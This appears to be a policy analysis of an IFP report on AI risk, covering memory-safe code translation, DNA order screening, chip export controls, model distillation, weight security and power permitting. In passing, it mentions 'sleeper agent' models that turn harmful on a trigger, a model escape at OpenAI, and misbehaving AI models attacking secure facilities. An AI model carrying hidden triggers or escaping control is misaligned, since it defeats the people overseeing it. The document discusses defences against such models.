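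IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that each repair costs $3,000. The average vulnerability then costs 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000. If 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, the code must contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities in total, or roughly one per thousand lines, for eliminating the memory errors to save $2 billion.

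These numbers are all uncertain, but the project would pay for itself even if it achieved only 5% of the estimated savings. If attackers exploited only one-tenth as many vulnerabilities, the savings would still be about $400 million.

It is harder to judge whether the translations would be good enough. In January 2026, AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to about 5,000 lines under supervision, according to daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. That limit is probably out of date, since a personal blog post, *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior*, describes an AI rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, that produced about a million lines of Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, so the rewrite had support that most volunteer projects lack.

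Translated code can pass every test and still behave differently in an untested case. Christopher Robinson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, says experts should review AI translations before use, in case they introduce new vulnerabilities. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a more cautious approach, developed for a DARPA research program. A language model translates the code but doesn't control the overall strategy, and the tool prioritizes safety and correctness over elegance.

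IFP accepts most of these limits in its proposal. It also expects attackers to switch to other methods, such as tricking employees, and acknowledges that safer code protects nobody until people install it. The project should therefore start with small libraries that have thorough tests and expand only if the translations prove reliable.

People have already replaced some important programs this way. A memory-safe version of sudo, which lets users run commands with an administrator's powers, is now the default in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) announced a $100,000 grant for the organization behind the memory-safe sudo. IFP is asking for $100 million, a thousand times as much.

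### Shared threat hunting

IFP wants internet, cloud, financial and security companies to pool data about suspicious activity so that they can follow one AI-driven campaign across thousands of targets. Pooling data could help companies notice break-ins that have already happened, which fixing code does not do. A bank would learn little from a single failed login from an unfamiliar server, but the same server appearing at 500 companies within an hour would be a clear warning.

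The systems for this don't exist yet. IFP suggests that companies build them with the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but gives no cost or timetable. It also wants AI to search networks continuously for the traces that investigators now look for only after a break-in. Companies that hold many other organizations' passwords would get extra protection, because an attacker who breaks into one can reach thousands of customers.

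IFP also proposes an AI Security Office, run by the War and Commerce departments, to look for "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a particular trigger makes them harmful. The office would begin as a pilot and test leading AI companies' systems. Ordinary software repairs can't deal with this danger because the fault would be in the model itself.

### Why biology favors attackers

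In cybersecurity, an AI system that finds a software flaw can also help fix it, and a company can send the fix to millions of computers in a day. IFP thinks biology is very different because attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders depend more on slow physical work.

The argument is convincing about the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and advice from a chatbot may not replace hands-on practice.

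In a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written test because participants had to do the work. The models may still have helped, since a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The trial also didn't test experts, and the models were more than a year old by December 2026.

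IFP notes that models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including those for troubleshooting laboratory work. Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. The company treated Claude Opus 5.5, described in a September 2026 system card, as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capabilities.

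These assessments don't contradict the trial, because a company can apply a safeguard as a precaution without proof that novices would succeed. But they make it unwise to assume the trial's result still holds. Factories and stockpiles take years to build, so waiting for a clear result would leave little time to act on it.

### Screening DNA orders

IFP's first layer of defense is to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it. Researchers routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that screening compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer is suspicious. The manufacturer then fills, delays or rejects the order.

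Many large suppliers already screen orders, but no US law requires it. Gammack, who heads one such company, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, and that a competitor who skips it may win the customer. He also warns that screening against databases of known threats may miss designs that AI has altered, so a law would have to improve the technology as well as require screening.

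The main bill is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that the bill provides for audits and for penalties of up to $750,000 for companies. Suppliers would also have to support ways of detecting when a customer splits an order between companies, without exposing legitimate customers' data.

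Support for mandatory screening of DNA synthesis is unusually broad. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counted 69 signatories, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. The letter asks Congress for a mandate that covers both DNA orders and the machines that make DNA.

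That support has not produced a law. In the spring, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* listed no action on the Senate bill since its introduction. ChinaTalk later described the bill as still moving through the Senate, alongside a narrower House bill. IFP wants Congress to pass the Senate bill's provisions as part of a larger bill, the American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act. In early December, Congress had about two and a half weeks left in its session, according to Jewish Insider's *Buffer zone bill advances through Senate committee in party-line vote* (2026). The screening bills face the same 3 January deadline as the disclosure bills.

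The executive branch has made more progress. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's screening framework in 2025 and was slow to replace it, but by November 2026 it had a new policy for federally funded science, which Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls workable. The policy appears to deliver part of what IFP asked of the White House science office. It doesn't cover privately funded customers, so someone planning an attack could evade it by avoiding federal money.

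A US law would also leave gaps abroad, since China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could still spread if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the United States. That requirement wouldn't give suppliers without American customers a reason to screen.

### Early warning, stockpiles and clean air

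Screening can't stop a natural outbreak or an attacker who avoids commercial suppliers. IFP therefore wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system. The agency would add *metagenomic sequencing* to its existing monitoring of travelers, wastewater and patients. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so unlike an ordinary test, it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

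Detecting an outbreak even modestly sooner could be valuable. If infections doubled every five days, detecting it 20 days earlier would mean facing one-sixteenth as many cases. But an alarm helps only if officials believe it and have a way to respond.

As a third layer of defense, IFP wants Congress to pay for respirators and medical supplies in the national stockpile, and to keep factories ready to make treatments for a new disease. It also wants the government to commit in advance to buying antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Respirators are particularly useful because they work before anyone has identified the pathogen or developed a vaccine.

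Cleaner indoor air has the same advantage. IFP recommends large trials of two technologies that could kill airborne germs in occupied rooms, far-UVC ultraviolet light and glycol vapors. Congress would then offer incentives for buildings to install air-cleaning equipment. It makes sense to wait for the trial results before paying for nationwide installation.

IFP gives no total cost for the stockpile, the factories or the air-cleaning program, which could easily be far more expensive than the early-warning system. It also says nothing about tracing an attack to whoever carried it out. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to tracing, because a government that fears being caught may be less likely to attack. Tracing would do less to deter an attacker who did not expect to survive.

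### Cost and delivery

Patchlight would cost an average of $800 million a year, almost ten times what IFP wants for CAISI but small compared with the damage from cyber incidents. The Patchlight proposal puts the cost of these incidents in American health care at more than $15 billion in 2023. If the project prevented 6% of losses on that scale each year, the savings in health care alone would cover its average annual cost.

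Implementation is a bigger worry than cost. Recommendation 13 names four agencies and puts none of them in charge, although IFP itself calls for clear roles. The delay in replacing the DNA screening framework shows that even a popular and fairly cheap measure can lose the White House's attention. IFP could reduce this risk by recommending that one agency be responsible for each project and that money be released in stages. Further funding for Patchlight should depend on how many hospitals and utilities have installed repairs, not on how many flaws AI has found.

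### The five criteria

Both recommendations do very well on the third criterion. Software repairs would reduce ordinary crime, and respirators and early warnings would help in a natural pandemic. The benefits are least certain for spending on large-scale code translation and air cleaning, but pilot projects can test them first.

The measures also would not slow the use of existing AI, and Patchlight would speed it up by giving AI tools to organizations that can't afford them. DNA screening would delay some legitimate research, but it would burden DNA suppliers and their customers, not AI developers. None of the measures restricts AI research, so they satisfy the first criterion if it applies only to restrictions.

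A screening law would do better on the fourth criterion than the current voluntary system, because careful suppliers would no longer lose orders to careless ones. Patchlight could put the most responsible AI companies at a disadvantage if only they donated access to their models. The government could avoid this by requiring every large company to contribute in order to receive incentives such as faster data center approval.

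The fifth criterion needs more attention than IFP gives it. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Large DNA suppliers could favor requirements that small competitors can't afford. Shared threat hunting could also let the NSA see ordinary people's internet activity, and IFP proposes no limits on how the agency could use that information. Congress should limit the use of shared data to tracking attacks and require companies to remove personal details before sharing it.

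## Chip controls, copying and theft of models

IFP estimates that China's best AI models trail America's by about eight months. Recommendations 15 to 19 are meant to lengthen that lead by limiting China's access to chips and stopping rivals from copying or stealing American models. By early December 2026, three chip bills that IFP supports were close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. However, chip controls fit IFP's own criteria poorly, because they also slow the spread of AI where it poses no special danger.

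### Why IFP wants a longer lead

IFP expects a longer lead over China to make caution easier for American companies and officials to justify. If an American company stops improving its models for six months to make them safer, an eight-month lead over its Chinese rivals shrinks to two months, while a two-year lead shrinks to 18 months. IFP also expects a longer lead to strengthen the US position in talks with China.

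This calculation assumes that Chinese research continues at its present pace. If Chinese companies automated their research and doubled their speed, which is the situation that worries IFP, they would close an eight-month gap in four months.

IFP focuses on computing power because governments can control it for years at a time. Ideas and training data spread easily, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. Leading AI companies also use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, so a chip shortage would slow a rival's research as well as its business.

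Even a large advantage in compute is temporary. IFP notes that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a company with one-hundredth of America's computing power could train today's best model in about two years without buying another chip, if it kept up with efficiency gains.

### How China gets American chips

Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) describes three stages in making an AI chip. One company designs the circuit, a foundry prints it on silicon, and a packaging company adds connections and tests the result. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry.

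Foundries depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the *deep-ultraviolet* (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. It extended the ban to the best DUV machines in 2023. Because so few companies can do each step of chipmaking, a handful of governments can decide who gets the chips.

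IFP credits the equipment controls with giving the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in *producing* AI computing power. But it puts the American advantage in *access* to computing power at only about tenfold, because China gets American technology in four ways:

- **Approved sales:** The US government has allowed sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200.
- **Smuggling:** Traders divert restricted chips to Chinese buyers.
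- **Foundries:** Companies in third countries may order chips from TSMC or Samsung on behalf of Chinese customers. IFP says the government chose not to enforce the rules against this.
- **Cloud rental:** Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in foreign data centers, which was legal when IFP wrote. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 this way, on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand.

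If IFP's figures are right, most of China's AI computing depends on these four routes. Suppose the United States produces 100 units of computing power and China produces one. For the American advantage in access to fall to tenfold, about eight of the 100 units must reach China, leaving roughly 92 against nine. If the United States produces 50 units instead, about 3.6 must reach China. China would then receive 7% or 8% of American output, which would make up 78% to 89% of its computing power. This estimate is rough because it ignores other countries and treats production as the total stock of chips. It still suggests that closing the four routes would matter more in the short run than slowing China's own factories.

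### The November rule on cloud rental and foundries

The government has acted on two of the routes since IFP published its report. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on chip shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

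Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

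The threshold applies to a single data center or a linked group of them, so a Chinese company might avoid the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training one huge model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would work much better for running many separate AI agents, which automated AI research requires. BIS could close this gap by counting each customer's rentals together, but data center operators would then have to report who their customers are.

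The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new legal authority. A clear law would be safer than relying on the rule alone.

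The rule also tightens controls on foundries. In January 2025, BIS had told them to check their customers more carefully in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Exame, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese designers could still get some advanced chips through independent packaging companies without a US license. In August, a House member urged the government to enforce the customer checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

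Foundries must now presume that a chip is a restricted AI chip if it is made with "16/14-nanometer" or newer technology and exceeds a set number of transistors. (Smaller numbers generally mean newer methods that fit more transistors into the same space.) Most Chinese designers can no longer rebut that presumption. TSMC responded by stopping some Chinese orders unless the customer has a US license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). This will mostly limit Chinese designers to older 28- and 40-nanometer methods, without the fast memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need.

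### The three chip bills

Congress is close to passing all three chip bills that IFP recommends. The Senate's version of the defense bill already included them by 11 November, when *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the White House had commented on them but not endorsed them. In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final version. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, this was the last approval the bills needed.

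| Bill | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then impose US controls if they refuse | Machines that Chinese factories already own |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class Nvidia chips to China for at least 18 months; limit Chinese use of overseas data centers | Sales of the older H200 |
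| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Chips that China makes itself |

Congress still has to pass the defense bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the chances are good. But last year Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove a similar measure that would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

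**The MATCH Act.** IFP considers DUV immersion machines the most important bottleneck in making AI chips, and wants to ban them from all of China instead of only from certain factories. The Senate bill gives the administration 150 days to reach agreement with allies, plus up to 90 more under some conditions, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If talks fail and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict equipment made by foreign companies too. If it becomes law at the end of December, the deadline would fall between late May and late August 2027. IFP notes that BIS could act sooner under its existing powers.

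An earlier version would have made it nearly impossible for ASML to maintain restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that toolmakers will now need US permission for this work but won't be banned outright from doing it. The change could matter a great deal because Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, by one estimate, and rely on the manufacturer to keep them running well.

**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would mostly turn current policy into law. President Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, but the bill would leave the government free to approve those sales again. If the bill becomes law in December, its restrictions would last at least 18 months, until mid-2028, which is past the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

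**The Chip Security Act.** One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a known server and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. Nvidia and others in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. Around the time of Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its own location-tracking software. This undercuts the claim that tracking is impossible, though it doesn't show that the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

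### A registry of chips

Under recommendation 18, BIS would make sure American chipmakers know who their customers are and would collect this information in a registry. Investigators could compare the registry with location checks to find diverted chips, and inspectors could use it to look for undeclared data centers.

The November rule partly addresses this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. But each exporter keeps its own records, so BIS would need to combine them to follow a chip through several owners.

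The registry wouldn't cover Chinese-made chips, so IFP's plan depends on the equipment controls keeping China's own production small.

### Copying models through distillation

To distill a model, a company sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to imitate the responses. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation is adversarial when a rival does it without permission.

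Copying is cheap because the teacher model's owner has already paid for the hardest part of training. Modern models develop many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems repeatedly and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. A student model can learn from the finished solutions without repeating the failed attempts.

IFP argues that the smaller a student model is relative to its teacher, the less it gains from distillation. A small model has fewer weights in which to store knowledge and skills, so it may imitate the form of an answer without being able to solve new problems. Large students need many chips to train and run, which is why IFP's first proposal against distillation is tighter chip controls. IFP gives no figures for how quickly the gains shrink as the student gets smaller, so it's hard to tell how much protection those controls would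 provide.

The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have started to share information through the Frontier Model Forum to combat copying, according to Patria.cz's *OpenAI, Google a Anthropic se spojují proti čínským kopiím svých AI modelů*. If one company catches a network of fake accounts, it can warn the others before the same people try them. But the companies have shared less than they would like because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows.

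IFP therefore wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department to say clearly that companies may share threat intelligence. It also wants Congress to pass the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The current text gives companies only an *affirmative defense*, which they would probably raise late in a lawsuit, after handing over many documents, so IFP would also require courts to dismiss such cases promptly. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) also favor legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

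Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance for AI.

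New guidance would probably be enough if companies only shared information to catch fake accounts, because that information closely resembles the technical data covered by the 2014 statement and doesn't involve prices or business plans. But neither the 2014 statement nor a rule about distillation would clearly permit companies to agree to slow their research.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving companies antitrust protection only if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the models' risks. The releases would give the public something in return for the protection and provide an alternative to Chinese open models. But nobody can recall published weights if the tests missed a danger.

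The intelligence-sharing bill is not one of the three measures cleared for the defense bill, so it faces the same 3 January deadline as the disclosure bills. IFP's last proposal on copying is for CAISI and industry to write common guidelines. A separate bipartisan bill from October closely resembles this proposal and would give the job to NIST, CAISI's parent agency (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

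### Could the lead reach two years?

IFP says its measures might extend the American lead to "over 2 years" in the best case, but its published figures don't quite add up to that.

| Step | Months added | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lead | — | 8 | Historical trends |
| End adversarial distillation | About 7 | 15 | An unnamed "US industry estimate" |
| Raise the compute advantage above 100-fold | "Several" | 18–21, if "several" means 3–6 | No calculation given |
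| Best case | — | "Over 2 years" | No calculation given |

The chip controls would have to add more than nine months to bring the total above 24, which is a lot for "several".

A two-year lead is possible under favorable assumptions. Without copying, the present eight-month lead would be 15 months. IFP links the eight-month lead to the present tenfold compute advantage. If each further tenfold increase adds another eight months, a 100-fold advantage without copying would give a lead of 23 months. The lead would pass two years at an advantage of about 133-fold, which fits IFP's phrase "well over 100x". The lead would be longer if copying currently hides some of the benefit of compute. If the tenfold advantage explains all 15 months, a 100-fold advantage would give a lead of 30 months.

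However, IFP also argues that chip controls make distillation less useful. If so, ending distillation after tightening the controls would add less than seven months, and adding the two gains would count part of the benefit twice.

The evidence for these inputs is weak. IFP's source for the tenfold compute advantage is its own "forthcoming work", so readers can't check the figure. The seven-month estimate comes from an industry that wants protection from copying and so has reason to emphasize the damage. A lead of more than two years is possible, but the government shouldn't plan on it.

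### Protecting model weights

Theft could erase the lead much faster than distillation, because a thief gets the model itself rather than only its answers. IFP believes well-resourced state hackers can already steal model weights from AI companies. If an American company built a model that could fully automate AI research, a thief could immediately use it to speed up their own research, limited mainly by how many chips they had.

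Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He doesn't cite a specific theft.

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that often works for the US government, uses five security levels for model weights. The lowest, SL-1, should stop amateurs, and SL-3 should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees. SL-4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the world's best state hackers, and SL-5 is meant to withstand their highest-priority operations. IFP says no commercial AI data center is close to SL-5.

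Recommendation 19 is for CAISI and the NSA to write security guidelines for industry, building on RAND's work, and for the government to build a small SL-4 or SL-5 data center. Companies could move especially sensitive weights there in an emergency, and researchers could use it to test dangerous models with less risk of an escape like the one at OpenAI in July.

RAND estimates that a pilot facility would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million, about four times what IFP wants to spend on CAISI each year. RAND is highly confident that its design could protect weights for five years using hardware already on sale. The estimate covers only a facility that runs finished models. The data centers where companies train those models would still need protection, and IFP doesn't say what that would cost.

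This secure site would be separate from the verifiable data center in recommendation 10, because letting outsiders check what happens inside a site makes it harder to secure. Every meter, data connection or inspector gives a spy, a disloyal employee or a misbehaving AI model another possible way to attack. IFP wants the secure site to allow as much checking as it safely can. Even so, the most dangerous models could end up in the buildings that a rival country is least able to inspect, which would make an international agreement harder to verify.

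Guidelines may also be too weak, because a company that ignored them would save money and time. Wiblin suggests Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. This would do more to prevent theft, but it would amount to a pause for any company that couldn't meet the standard.

### The case against chip controls

**Lost sales.** Hindustan Times reports that China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share for Tokyo Electron and the American toolmaker Applied Materials. The companies spend part of this money on the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors.

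In the case of chip designers, IFP replies that AI chips are scarce, so every one sold to China is one fewer for American organizations. This is a good answer for Nvidia, which can find other buyers and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but IFP has no similar answer for the companies that make chipmaking tools.

**Chinese self-reliance.** ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter rules would make China develop its own machines faster. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool market has already risen from under 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026. One lithography expert warns that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese company might take them apart to learn how they work.

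The controls may not have caused the growth in Chinese toolmaking, since China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Chinese factories also bought large numbers of foreign machines over part of the same period. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024.

There is better evidence that the controls have held back China's production of AI chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has to use DUV machines for work better suited to newer machines. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many silicon wafers for the same number of good chips. A Bernstein analyst says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. These facts come from an article in Hindustan Times, which opposes the MATCH Act, but they suggest that access to better tools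 matters a great deal.

Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how soon automated AI research might become dangerous. If it does within a few years, slowing China's chip production now could be very valuable. If the danger is 15 years away, the controls might mostly help create strong Chinese toolmakers that no foreign government can restrict.

**Slower use of technology elsewhere.** China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, it couldn't expand that production. The November rule reportedly led TSMC to hold back chips, including smartphone and self-driving processors, from designers outside China as well as inside it, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that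 chip designers in Israel, a close American ally, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

Some of this harm may be temporary, since the Financial Times expects the government to approve chips for consumer products. IFP also argues that better location tracking would allow more exports to friendly countries, because sellers could prove that the chips had stayed there. But the November rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. IFP's argument will be more convincing if BIS relaxes those requirements once tracking works.

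**Damage to cooperation.** Beijing has denounced the three bills, according to a July report by Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow AI research was another attempt to keep China behind. They would also have little reason to accept a slowdown if it kept China two years behind.

IFP responds that a larger lead gives the United States leverage, and Wiblin agrees that stronger controls would help if the country ever wants a treaty. The two governments talked about AI this autumn despite years of chip controls, so controls don't make talks impossible. But the talks produced no limits that either side could verify, and they took place before Congress had passed the new bills.

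Leverage is also useful only if the United States can offer something in return. A ban written into law would make it harder for a president to relax limits on chip sales as part of a deal. Congress could preserve that option by allowing exceptions under a verified agreement on dangerous AI research.

Controls can strain relations with allies too. On a visit to Beijing in November, the Dutch foreign minister said his government was focused on stopping the MATCH Act from passing, and the European Commission has also called on Congress to scrap it. Pressuring the Netherlands might secure its compliance but make it less willing to help with the next set of controls.

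### The five criteria

Chip controls do badly on the first criterion, which is to target only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm. A limit on chips affects Chinese hospitals and software companies as well as frontier AI developers. Controls on chipmaking equipment are broader still, because the same machines also make chips for cars.

The controls also conflict with the second criterion, against slowing the spread of existing AI. They can be expected to slow it in China, and the November rule has added delays elsewhere. The controls would meet the criterion only if IFP counted the benefits to the United States and its closest partners and ignored everyone else. Copying helps Chinese companies produce cheap models that people around the world use, so measures against distillation also slow the spread of AI, though to a lesser extent.

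IFP can make a better case under the third criterion. Chip controls could have military benefits even if automated research never became dangerous, but the lost sales and strained alliances are considerable drawbacks. Protecting weights is much easier to justify, because it would prevent theft of valuable technology however AI develops, and the pilot facility costs little.

The main argument for this whole group of recommendations is the fourth criterion, that policy shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It is easier for an American company to be careful if its rivals are far behind and can't copy its work. But the chip controls depend on where a company is based, so a cautious Chinese developer would lose access to chips while a reckless American one would keep it. Voluntary security guidelines have the same weakness as voluntary disclosure, so a legal minimum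 would work better.

These measures would avoid creating a new regulator, as the fifth criterion requires, but they would give existing officials a lot of discretion. BIS could delay a license to punish a company or grant one as a favor, and a chip registry would contain sensitive details about thousands of customers. Published licensing standards and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of abuse. The antitrust protection should cover only specific technical information, so that the largest AI companies can't use it to coordinate against smaller ones.

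## Electricity and data centers

AI chips need electricity and buildings, so IFP's plan for keeping American companies ahead also covers power plants, transmission lines and data centers. In recommendation 20, IFP asks Congress for more electrical capacity. Congress has already enacted much of this recommendation, in a law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. In recommendation 21, IFP asks Congress to make sure that companies can still build data centers despite growing public anger. Neither recommendation would require companies to use the extra computing power for customers or safety work, so both could speed up the research that IFP worries about.

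### Why a report on AI risk asks for power plants

IFP treats compute as the basis of the American lead over China, and a shortage of power would limit how much compute American companies can use. IFP also fears that anger at data centers will lead to blanket bans.

Its main forecast comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. Mondaq's *From Rejection To National Rulemaking* gives an estimate of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. This is close to EPRI's forecast, which implies a share of about 7% to 11% in 2028 if growth is steady. EPRI also projects that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030. The Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania produces about 2.5 gigawatts, so the largest runs would need the output of more than five such plants.

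New supply takes a long time to arrive. IFP cites a Department of Energy review which found that transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona and California, spent nearly two decades on permits and lawsuits, according to Grist's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*.

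China, by contrast, generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year, though the two were level in 2010. It added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. Three years at that rate would roughly match the capacity of the US grid, although wind and solar plants produce far less than their maximum over a year. These figures show that China can build quickly, but they are a poor measure of the AI race today, because most of China's electricity goes to factories and homes and its AI companies are short of chips, not power.

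IFP's argument for chip controls rests on the assumption that chips are scarcer than the power to run them. If so, more electricity would add little American compute until chip supply catches up, which also weakens the case for adding power urgently.

### Four reforms and a new law

The new law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it 62–33 in November, and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December. IFP had campaigned for it. In *It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress*, IFP co-founder Alec Stapp urged Democrats not to wait for their new majorities, because any deal would still need Trump's signature and some Republican votes. Ambitious permitting bills had already failed in 2022 and 2024.

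**Connecting to the grid.** Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator studies its effects and plans upgrades, which now often takes more than five years. IFP wants plants to connect sooner if they agree to cut their output when lines are congested, and data centers to get faster service if they agree to use less power at busy times. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, told the regional grid operators it oversees to justify or change their rules for large customers (*FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, The National Law Review, 2026).

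BAAJA requires grid operators to plan new power lines and power plants together. It also directs FERC to offer a lower rate to data centers that accept power interruptions, according to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). IFP wanted national rules and deadlines, but BAAJA lets states make many of the decisions about which data centers get power and on what terms.

**Permits.** IFP wants to simplify several laws, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It also wants to stop presidents from disrupting projects that already have permits. BAAJA does most of this. It sets deadlines of one or two years for environmental reviews, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). Opponents have 150 days to file certain lawsuits, and agencies generally can't revoke a permit that is in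 effect, according to CONTRACTOR's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. This protection covers both gas pipelines and wind farms.

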